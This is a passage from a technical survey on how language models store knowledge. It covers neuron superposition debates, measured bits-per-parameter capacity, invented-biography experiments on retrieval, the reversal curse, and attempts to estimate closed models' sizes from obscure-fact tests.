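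These results are good evidence that researchers can work with neurons directly, but weaker evidence about whether single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Superposition requires features that are rarely active, so a neuron that combines several of them should also be inactive most of the time and respond to a few distinct kinds of input. The short description "Colorado or tornadoes" predicts the neuron's activity well whether or not the two concepts are related. Using random text as the comparison also makes high scores easier to get. In a related test by Korznikov and colleagues, even dictionary entries held near random directions scored 0.87, so a high score does not guarantee that a unit is one of the model's own features. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

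### More neurons per token in larger models

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, the share fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, a family from Google, it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs is much higher.

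| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The dense models need a much larger share than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the difference is that the 7.8% doesn't count their model's shared expert, which is active on every token and which they left intact. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that they kept about 18% of the active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them, which is still well below the share that any Gemma 3 model needs.

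The router may account for some of the rest. An expert's neurons look very selective on the tokens the router sends to it, but the router has already sorted those tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used. That model's router depends much less on which token it receives, so the result may not carry over.

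Despite its title, the study does not test whether neurons mix unrelated concepts. A larger model may use more neurons per token because it detects more features of the text, and each neuron could still represent a single concept. The results are relevant to how practical it is to interpret a model neuron by neuron. Explaining one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model would involve considering 286,000 active neurons, although most of them probably matter very little to any particular question. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

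### Packing in the stream but not in the neurons

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two camps and believes that a typical transformer packs features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, because a model with spare capacity does not need to pack features.

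One reason is noise. Linsefors, who has worked on toy models of computation in superposition, thinks that packing everywhere would cause too much interference. A rough calculation shows how this could happen. In a stream with 1,000 dimensions, random directions overlap by about 0.03, so 20 active features add an error of about 0.14 to the reading of another feature. One such error is tolerable, but if every layer computed on packed neurons and added a fresh error of that size to the stream, the combined error after 50 layers would be about 1, as large as the signal.

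A network could remove some of this noise as it computes, as the toy models do with ReLU and a negative bias. Linsefors suspects that such error correction is usually not worthwhile. Neurons used to correct errors are not available for anything else, so packing concepts more tightly into neurons may not save any neurons overall.

The residual stream also needs compression much more than an MLP layer does, because it is the bottleneck between layers. An MLP layer only has to hold its own intermediate results briefly.

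The remaining reason is empirical evidence from VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into separate components. VPD finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons, but if the neurons were packed, we would expect more. This argument depends on VPD finding nearly all the components, and experience with sparse autoencoders suggests caution about any count from a decomposition method.

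Linsefors's position fits much of the other evidence. The harmful connection from "IN" to "utions" in the tiny transformer runs through the residual stream and involves no neurons. The overlap Liu and colleagues measured in larger models is also between directions in the stream. In the toy models, squared error led networks to store features in superposition but not to compute with them.

If Linsefors is right, sparse autoencoders may still be needed for the residual stream despite Cammarata's findings about neurons. Each neuron applies its own non-linear function, which favors aligning features with individual neurons. The stream's individual coordinates have nothing comparable, so there is little reason to expect any one of them to be interpretable.

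Language models can store far more facts than they have neurons without mixing unrelated concepts in single neurons, because a fact does not need a neuron to itself. In an MLP layer with 4,000 neurons and 8 million weights, each neuron has 2,000 weights, so one neuron that responds to French cities can make "France", "Europe" and "euro" all more likely. Several such neurons together can single out an answer that none of them determines alone, as in a compositional code. How much the layer can store therefore depends on the number of weights rather than directly on the number of neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

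That figure leaves room for a neuron to have different jobs at different times, which is the arrangement that packing would favour.

### Telling packing from coarse grouping

According to 高, Cammarata thinks it would not be hard to score how clean a network is by activating neurons under controlled conditions, switching them off and searching for blind spots. Such a score would not settle the dispute, because both explanations allow neurons that are quiet, predictable and easy to describe. They differ in what information a layer preserves. Suppose a narrow layer has one neuron for both vans and taxis, which are equally common. If the neuron is coarse, the layer has lost one bit, and no decoder can recover which vehicle it was. If the layer instead packs both concepts into that neuron, the other neurons still carry the difference, and a non-linear decoder trained on the whole layer should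 usually find it.

A successful decoder would only show that the information is present. To show that the network uses it, researchers would also have to find a later neuron that reads the combination, and the hidden car example failed that test. Tigges and colleagues have traced two circuits in which a model distinguishes a neuron's different meanings. Tracing circuits for a random sample of neurons would indicate how common this is.

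Whether two concepts that a neuron responds to are related is a matter of judgement, and people may imagine connections. Researchers could check for this by showing judges pairs of concepts from the same neuron mixed with pairs from different neurons, without saying which are which. If the judges call both kinds of pair related equally often, they are imagining the apparent connections.

Researchers could also retrain the same network from different random weights. Under packing, or the accidental sharing that Lecomte and colleagues described, many pairings are about equally good, so most should change from run to run. In a layer of 4,000 neurons, a given pair of concepts would share a neuron by chance in about one run out of 4,000. If "diy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron in run after run, something about the two concepts must be causing it.

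## Random strings and the number of bits a parameter holds

What a network has learned has to fit in its weights, but ordinary text is poor material for measuring how much fits. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" may have stored that sentence or learned the fact from hundreds of others. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this ambiguity by training transformers on random strings.

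### Strings with nothing to infer

Each token in a random string is an independent, uniform draw from the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, each token carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits, and a string of 64 tokens carries 704 bits. Neither earlier tokens nor other strings help predict the next token, so a model that has never seen a string needs at least 704 bits on average to encode it. If a trained model needs only 104, the other 600 bits must be in its weights.

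With real text, part of the saving comes from general knowledge of the language. Morris and colleagues call this part generalisation. They call the rest, the information a model holds about its particular training set, unintended memorisation. Their formal definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string. No algorithm can compute this in general, so in practice they compare code lengths:

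$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\; \ell_{\text{ref}}(x) - \ell_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $\ell_\theta(x)$ is the code length of the string $x$ under the trained model, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is its code length under a reference model that represents general knowledge. For random strings, the right reference is uniform guessing, which gives a code length of 704 bits. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a large model trained on the full data distribution. Less would count as memorised under a better reference model, so the results for real text depend partly on the choice of reference model.

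The capacity of a model is the largest total it can memorise from any dataset $D$:

$$C = \max_D \sum_{x \in D} m(x)$$

### Adding strings until the total stops growing

Nobody can try every dataset, so Morris and colleagues trained each design on larger and larger sets of random strings, for a million steps each time. A model memorises nearly all of a small set, so the total amount it memorises rises in step with the amount of data. Beyond a certain dataset size the total levels off, and this plateau is the estimate of capacity.

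The amount of information stored by a model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or about 3.1 megabytes. (One figure caption gives 23.9 megabytes, which should be megabits.) This is enough for about 35,700 strings of 704 bits. The model could store a set of 10,000 such strings completely, but only a little over a third of the information in a set of 100,000. Across models of up to about 20 million parameters, the plateau was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

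Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits per weight raised the average capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Capacity was equal to about 22% of the bits in a 16-bit weight and 12% of those in a 32-bit weight.

Removing precision after training can do more damage. *Bits and Memories* (2026) reports that rounding the weights of finished language models to eight bits did almost no harm. At four bits, a model with 410 million parameters lost nearly three-quarters of its ability to recite training passages word for word. The average number of tokens it recited correctly before its first error fell from about 28 of 32 to about 12. Its perplexity on ordinary text, which is 2 to the power of the code length per token, rose by about 70%, adding 0.77 bits per token to the code length. Four bits can just hold 3.6 bits of information, but ordinary training does not optimize the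 weights to keep that information after rounding.

### Eight billion parameters and fifteen trillion tokens

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues compare such a model with a training set of 15 trillion tokens, which they say takes up around 7 terabytes. That is about 2,000 times the model's capacity. The 7-terabyte figure looks like an underestimate because it allows less than half a byte per token, so the real ratio is probably larger. The model has room for about 0.002 bits per token, regardless of how many bytes the training set takes up.

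The model therefore cannot have stored most of its training text word for word. But it could have stored some of that text, because a model need not spread its capacity evenly. The same 29 billion bits would hold about 41 million random strings of 64 tokens in full.

This calculation extrapolates far beyond the capacity measurements, which stop at about 20 million parameters, 400 times fewer than 8 billion. Morris and colleagues also trained models of 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, but only to test predictions about membership inference, the task of telling whether a given text was in the training set. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the link between size and storage to estimate undisclosed parameter counts, and cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Even if that range held at such sizes, two models that store the same amount of knowledge could differ twofold in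 size. A real model's weights also serve other purposes. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge crowds out random facts, leaving them orders of magnitude less room than the parameter count suggests.

### Memorisation falls once the model is full

When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text, unintended memorisation again rose with dataset size until it approached the model's capacity, then fell. A full model can reduce its loss further only by using its weights more efficiently, and learning a pattern that many sentences share reduces the bits needed to encode all of them. The reference model has also learned the common patterns, so the bits the trained model saves by using them don't count as memorised.

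The 2025 abstract described this change as the point where grokking begins. The version for a 2026 conference, *How much can language models memorize?*, says only that models begin to generalise. The later description is better because grokking happens late in a single training run on a fixed dataset, while this change appears across separate models trained on datasets of different sizes.

Morris and colleagues also found double descent near the point where the training data fills the model's capacity. In double descent, the test loss (the loss on data the model did not train on) falls, rises to a peak where the model has only just enough capacity to fit its training data, and then falls again. Researchers usually see it when they train larger and larger networks, but it can also appear when they keep the network fixed and add data.

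Fitting a straight line $y = a + bx$ shows why that is a problem. Suppose the true value of $y$ is always 0, but every measurement is 0.5 too high or too low.

- With one measurement, 0.5 at $x = 1$, infinitely many lines fit. Gradient descent starting from $a = b = 0$ finds the one with the smallest weights, $a = b = 0.25$. At $x = 2$ it is wrong by 0.75.
- With a second measurement, −0.5 at $x = 1.2$, only one line fits both. Its slope is −5, and at $x = 2$ it is wrong by 4.5.
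- With a hundred measurements, no line fits them all. The errors largely cancel, and the best line stays close to 0.

A fitted line predicts worst when its two parameters have to fit exactly two measurements. Morris and colleagues make the same comparison in bits and find that test error peaks roughly where the information in the dataset matches the model's capacity. They suggest that a model with more data than this can no longer store examples one by one, so it has to store what they have in common.

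*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models, and suggests that ordinary training practices such as early stopping may prevent it. Another possible reason, based on the capacity figures, is that these models train on far more text than they can store, so they should be far past the peak. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) does report a similar switch in another family of generative models. As the training set grows, their perplexity rises and then falls, and they become about as good at recovering unseen samples as training samples.

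A network can generalise before it reaches capacity, though. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on modular division. With modulus 113, the answers in the training set come to about 43,300 bits, which by their capacity estimate would take some 55,000 parameters to memorise. Across the moduli they tested, some models with more than enough capacity for the whole training set still learned the rule without memorising first. Song and Ye measured how long models took to memorise random data with the same information content, and how long they took to learn the rule. Larger models did both faster, but memorising sped up more. The size at which memorising became faster than learning the rule closely tracked the size at which grokking began (rank correlation 0.99 over ten moduli), although it was typically 48% too high. Whether a network memorises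 its training data depends on its capacity and also on whether training reaches memorisation or the rule first.

### How far the figure depends on training

Memorising gets much slower as a model fills up. Song and Ye's models needed about 37 passes to memorise random data that took up a tenth of their estimated capacity, and about 3,100 passes for data that took up half of it. Stopping training too early will therefore make a model's capacity look smaller than it is, because the model could still have memorised more.

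In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) tested this with a 2.2-million-parameter model and random 704-bit strings. They also trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of new weights added to a model whose own weights stay frozen.

| What they trained | Parameters | Bits per parameter after 16,000 steps | After 64,000 | After 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
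| Large adapter on all layers | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| Small adapter on MLP layers | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| Small adapter on attention layers | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |

The figure for the whole model is close to the 3.83 bits that Morris and colleagues measured at the same precision, so this replicates their result. The readings were still rising at the end of training, but by then doubling the training time added only 2–4% for the whole model. Even if each further doubling added 3%, training a thousand times longer would raise the figure by only about a third.

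The adapter results suggest that 3.6 bits per parameter is not a general constant. With almost the same number of parameters, an adapter on the MLP layers stored 51% more than one on the attention layers. An adapter on a frozen model with random weights stored 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's output layer could not give any token a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that scaled up the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

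The measured number of bits per parameter varies with the set-up. Song and Ye measured only 0.785. They trained their networks with strong weight decay and with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, while Tan and colleagues used neither. The tasks also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to these settings. *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports 1.7 bits for a model of time series and 1.0 for an image classifier. Extra computation doesn't seem to increase capacity. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that running a model's layers four times in a loop left the storage of invented facts at about 2 bits per parameter.

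### A challenge to linear scaling

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier experiments made transformers look worse at storage than they are. With a fixed batch size and number of steps, doubling the dataset halves the number of times the model sees each item, so the larger datasets get less training per item. Basareh and colleagues instead showed one-layer transformers every fact at every step, for up to 40,000 steps, and tuned the training settings much more thoroughly. The facts were random triples of a subject, a relation and an object. The smallest width $d$ that stored all $N$ of them followed

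$$d = 2.756\,\ln(N + 80.6) - 10.09$$

The width grows only with the logarithm of $N$, so the number of facts a model can store appears to grow exponentially with its width. This advantage disappeared when Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, and the attention and MLP weights then had to grow faster than the number of facts.

The exponential growth does not mean that each parameter holds more and more information. In the largest experiment, 49,920 facts carried about 700,000 bits, and the attention and MLP layers had only 4,617 parameters. If those layers held everything, each parameter would hold about 152 bits, which is impossible for a 32-bit number. The rest of the information must be in the table of token vectors, which grows with the dataset because it has one row for each subject and object. Here it had 16,640 rows and made up 99% of all parameters. When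 Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off. Their results show that a narrow network can make good use of a large table and that careless tuning distorts measurements of capacity, but they don't contradict the idea that total capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

### What code lengths can miss

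The definition of unintended memorisation counts a string only once its code length drops below the reference, which is 704 bits here. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the model had already learned from Wikipedia text, so its predictions favoured language and it initially needed 1,165 bits on average to encode a random string. If training changed the weights enough to shorten one string's code from 1,165 to 800 bits, the measure would not count the 365-bit reduction because 800 is still above the reference. Some runs with large datasets scored exactly zero.

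Weights can also hold information that does not appear in the model's current outputs. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) tracked complex passages that the billion-parameter Pythia model had been trained on only once. The model failed to recite some passages at one checkpoint but recited them at a later one, without training on them again in between. Adding random noise to the weights could also make the model recite them. Code lengths detect such passages better than a test of exact recitation does, and Duan and colleagues use the model's loss to find them. But a passage that takes many bits to encode under the current weights may take far fewer after a small change to the weights, and a capacity measured at a single checkpoint leaves out that difference.

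## Invented biographies: what is stored and what can be retrieved

Random strings make stored information easy to count, but people ask language models for facts, usually in different words from the text that stated them. To study storage and recall together, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, drew each person's attributes at random and turned them into short biographies. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." A language model trained only on these texts has no source of information about Anya except her biography.

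### The information in a biography

Every value of an attribute is equally likely, which makes the total easy to calculate.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| City of work | follows from the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

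The biographies also contain information about which names exist. With 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 last names, there are 160 million possible full names. Picking out a million of them takes about $\log_2 160 = 7.3$ bits per person. Together with the other biographical details, this brings the total for a dataset of a million people to about 55 million bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models* (a later part of the same series), measured how much of this a model has stored from the drop in code length, as Morris and colleagues later did with random strings. A model that knows nothing about the people needs 27.3 bits for a name and 47.6 bits for the attributes. If a trained model needs only $\ell_{\text{name}}$ and $\ell_{\text{attr}}$ bits on average, then for $N$ people

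$$\text{stored bits} = N\,\big[(27.3 - \ell_{\text{name}}) + (47.6 - \ell_{\text{attr}})\big]$$

Suppose a model with 20 million parameters has trained on a million people and now needs 20.5 bits for a name and 10 bits for the attributes. It has stored 6.8 + 37.6 = 44.4 bits per person, or 44.4 million in total, which is 2.2 bits per parameter. (Even a perfect model needs 19.9 bits for a name, because any of the million people could come next.)

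The calculation includes only the tokens that state a name or an attribute, so predicting stock phrases doesn't count. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, on average over datasets drawn in this way, the weights must hold at least about this much information. This is not guaranteed for a single known dataset, because a designer could build the answers into the network's structure.

### Two bits per parameter

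An exposure is one encounter with a fact during training, whatever the wording. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for datasets of 10,000 to 10 million people and for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, whether deep or shallow. It also held when Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the attributes with random codes of many lengths. After 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

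Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 barely changed capacity, so these models use only about a quarter of the bits in an 8-bit weight. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. *Bits and Memories* found the same contrast between 8-bit and 4-bit rounding for passages that models had memorised word for word.

Mixture-of-experts models also store facts efficiently. With 32 experts per layer, a model used less than a tenth of its parameters on any one token, yet its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model. After 1,000 exposures, models without any MLP layers had the same capacity per parameter as models with them, so attention weights can store facts too. After 100 exposures, they stored at least 1.5 times less per parameter.

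Poor data did much more damage. In one experiment, seven eighths of the training text was junk: biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. With 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the model stored a twentieth as much about them as it did without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, it stored less, by a factor of 1.3, than a model that had 100 exposures and no junk. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 biographies did no harm.

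Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. The token had no preset meaning, so the model had to learn during training that it marked useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that web addresses could have the same effect in ordinary training data, for example by marking every paragraph from Wikipedia.

They also estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The comparison assumes, but they did not measure, that the 20.5 billion words in these sources contain under 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. The model would also need about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and most facts in ordinary text appear far less often.

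### Why 2 bits and not 3.6

Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits per parameter with random strings, nearly twice the figure for the biographies. Differences in what was counted cannot explain much of this gap. Morris and colleagues counted every token of every string, while the biography measure excludes whatever a model has to learn about English. But the biographies use fewer than 300 sentence templates, which take up very little room next to the 500 million bits of facts in the largest of these datasets.

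Training time is a better candidate. Capacity doubled when exposures increased from 100 to 1,000. Allen-Zhu and Li expect little gain from further training. But models reached capacity slowly in the experiments by Song and Ye and by Tan and colleagues, which suggests that 1,000 exposures may be too few.

The two tasks also require different kinds of recall. A model only has to recall a random string from its first tokens, but it has to recall an attribute from a person's name in many different sentences. Models stored slightly less per parameter when each person had only one biography with fixed wording, possibly because they used some capacity to store the exact sentences. Flexible recall therefore doesn't seem to use up capacity, and much of the gap probably comes from the length and settings of training. Training one model design on both kinds of data, with the same number of exposures,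 would test this.

### Memorised but out of reach

The fixed-wording result also means that a model can store nearly 2 bits per parameter and still be almost useless for answering questions. In the 2023 experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on one biography per person, always with the facts in the same order. It learned to complete the biographies almost perfectly. They then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people, but it got only 9.7% of the same kinds of questions right for the other half. Larger models and more passes over the biographies did not solve the problem.

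| Biographies per person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, facts in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, facts in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to predict a person's attributes from the model's final activation vectors at different points in a biography. When each person had one fixed biography, the classifier predicted the employer with about 2% accuracy, close to guessing, until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the combination of everything before it, including the birth date and the university. A question about Anya's employer contains only her name, which is not enough to retrieve the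 employer.

After training on five shuffled wordings, the classifier could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography stated any of them. Shuffling explains this well, because a university that sometimes comes after the employer is an unreliable guide to the employer, whereas the person's name always comes first. In another test, the model was given only a name, and the classifiers' accuracy closely matched the accuracy of the model's answers. The classifiers alone would be weak evidence about what the model uses, but here changing the training text changed both the stored attributes and the answers.

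Only some of the people need several biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, while the original people kept their single shuffled ones. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, presumably because the model had learned from the celebrities to store facts under names. Adding ordinary text from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect, so the varied examples need to resemble the rest. Mixing questions about half the people into training from the start also raised accuracy on the other half, to 86.6% with only one fixed biography each.

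Large commercial models have seen most well-known facts in many wordings, but they still store some that they cannot easily recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the text that precedes it in the article, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but did not know 25–33% of them when answering without reasoning. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly.

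The standard for knowing a fact was stricter than the standard for encoding it, which exaggerates the gap. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, even if it had no particular difficulty with recall. The comparison between common and rare facts is more convincing because the same standards apply to both. In the leading models, rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely than common ones to be encoded, but often more than 25 points less likely to be known.

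### From the description back to the name

Some of the hardest questions require recalling a fact in reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported that a model trained on "A is B" generally does not learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes how they tested this by training models on invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film called *A Journey Through Time*. When a model had only seen the name before the description, it was no more likely to produce the correct name than a random one when given the description.

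Next-token training offers a simple explanation. In a sentence that starts with Daphne's name, the model learns to predict the film from the name but never has to predict the name from the film. The weights then link the name, as the key, to the film, as the value. In an associative memory, this does not automatically create a link in the other direction.

The test is fair only if the reversed statement is also true. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always give a valid inverse. For example, "Alice is a doctor" does not justify answering "Alice" when someone asks for the name of a doctor. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used artificial data to separate word order from the meaning of relations. It attributes the failure mainly to the order of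 the training text, and training on both orders largely removed it.

Several changes to training help:

- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which predicts the next token, with GLM, which also learns to fill in missing text. On one reversal task, Llama scored 0% and GLM about 80%.
- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved reversal.
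- Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept next-token prediction and changed only the training data. A model with a billion parameters reached 50% on reversal tasks, compared with almost zero before.

These methods may not make the model store a single fact that it can retrieve in either direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) that models trained to fill in hidden words learned the reverse direction only if training had made them predict the name. Their measurements of the models' activation vectors suggest that the models store the two directions separately. If so, a model that can answer in both directions may be using capacity twice for one fact.

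The models that Calderon and colleagues tested still did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. They did equally well on both when the questions were multiple-choice, which the researchers take as a sign that the problem is recall. But a multiple-choice question supplies the name, so a model can answer it using only the forward link, by recalling what it knows about each person listed and choosing the one who fits. Reasoning could help with open questions in the same way, by letting the model suggest names and check them.

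### Rare facts compete with everything else

Facts also compete for capacity with everything else in the training text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text in different proportions. When biographies made up 30% or less of the mixture, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing about the 1.28 million people described. At 40%, it recalled about 80% of their attributes. With the proportion fixed, models below a certain size likewise learned almost nothing, but slightly larger ones learned most of the biographies.

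More training barely helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures to each biography when the biographies made up 20% of the text.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating a model as a knapsack with limited room, which training fills with whatever lowers the loss most. Suppose a fact comes up once in a billion tokens. Each bit the model stores about it lowers the average loss by a billionth of a bit per token. If the same room could lower the loss on web text by two billionths, an ideal learner would leave out every fact with that frequency. A larger model has already learned the more useful patterns in the web text, and at some size the next pattern would lower the loss less than the facts would. The change is abrupt because this happens at about the same size for all of these facts.

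If the loss on web text falls with capacity $M$ as $C + A M^{-\alpha}$, one more bit of capacity lowers it by $\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$. The lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing is therefore

$$f_{\text{min}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Gu and colleagues measured $\alpha = 0.283$, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. In a test with biographies of widely varying frequency, the observed exponent was 1.152. At that rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are roughly 14 times rarer. Larger models in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families could also generally answer questions about less popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page visits.

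This theory describes a model that has finished training and used its capacity as well as possible. In actual training, the number of steps needed below the threshold rose at least exponentially as biographies became a smaller share of the text. Junk text did less harm in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, where 1,000 exposures repaired most of the damage. One likely reason is that their junk described random people who appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them, so storing it had little benefit. Web text contains useful patterns that can keep taking up capacity that biographies could use.

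The theory also implies that removing some facts from the training data can help a model learn more facts overall. When Gu and colleagues kept half of the 1.28 million biographies, without reducing the share of the text they made up, each remaining person appeared twice as often and accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. Keeping 56% gave 40%, but keeping 62.5% put the people below the threshold again, and accuracy fell back to near zero. Stating facts more briefly helps for the same reason. With real biographies from Wikipedia, adding short entries of name, birth date and occupation, equal to 30% of the original text, increased the number of facts learned 20-fold.

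A model doesn't necessarily know every fact about a famous subject. Among the most prominent places and institutions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, models got the name right in 73% of cases on average but the founding year in only 47%. Few of the many texts that mention a famous bridge include the year it opened.

### Estimating a model's size from the facts it knows

Since larger models know rarer facts, Bojie Li, the author of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, proposed using obscure questions to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. The first version appeared in April 2026. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, many of them about founding years or little-known computer scientists. Li fitted a line to the scores of open models of known size:

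$$\text{accuracy} = a \log_{10}(\text{parameters}) + b$$

The revised version covers 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and every tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points to the score. The fitted line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction range extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict the score better than the number active on each token, in line with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that idle experts also store facts.

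The limit on bits per parameter inspired the method, but it gives almost no information about the size of these models. A founding year carries about 9 bits, so 1,400 such facts would fit in about 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. The estimates depend entirely on closed models following the same line as open ones.

The size estimates are also very sensitive to scoring, because a difference of 5 percentage points doubles the estimated size. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Wrong answers lost points, and the paper stated that scores could go below zero, but Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* that the code raised negative scores on each level to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often, and made the fitted line less steep. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had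 incorrect reference answers, for example because two researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, which Sturb and LawrenceC offer as evidence that the method is unstable, not as a better estimate.

Li largely agreed, listing estimates for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters under various reasonable settings, and accepted that the method could not yet reliably size closed models. A better fit to open models does not settle which setting is right, because Sturb and LawrenceC found a setting that fitted open models even more closely than Li's original choice but gave sizes for closed models that seemed far too low.

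The revised version removes the penalty for wrong answers and estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two or three of the open models have more than about a trillion parameters, so estimates above that size rely on extending the line beyond most of the data. Without a penalty, declining to answer scores the same as a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at 236 billion parameters, far below the older Opus 4.6, and Li attributes this to more frequent refusals.

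A different result held up under every check Sturb and LawrenceC tried. Among open models of the same size, newer ones knew no more obscure facts than older ones, even though they were much better at reasoning. In the revised version, the same holds for models released up to June 2026. Developers have learned to get more skill from a given number of parameters, but there is no sign yet that they can fit in more rare facts.

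## A fact memory built without training

Capacity measurements show how much a network has stored, but not how its weights store it. One way to study this is to skip training and set the weights by formula, so that the purpose of each one is known. The simplest memory of this kind is a single grid of weights, which Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972.

### Three capitals in four weights
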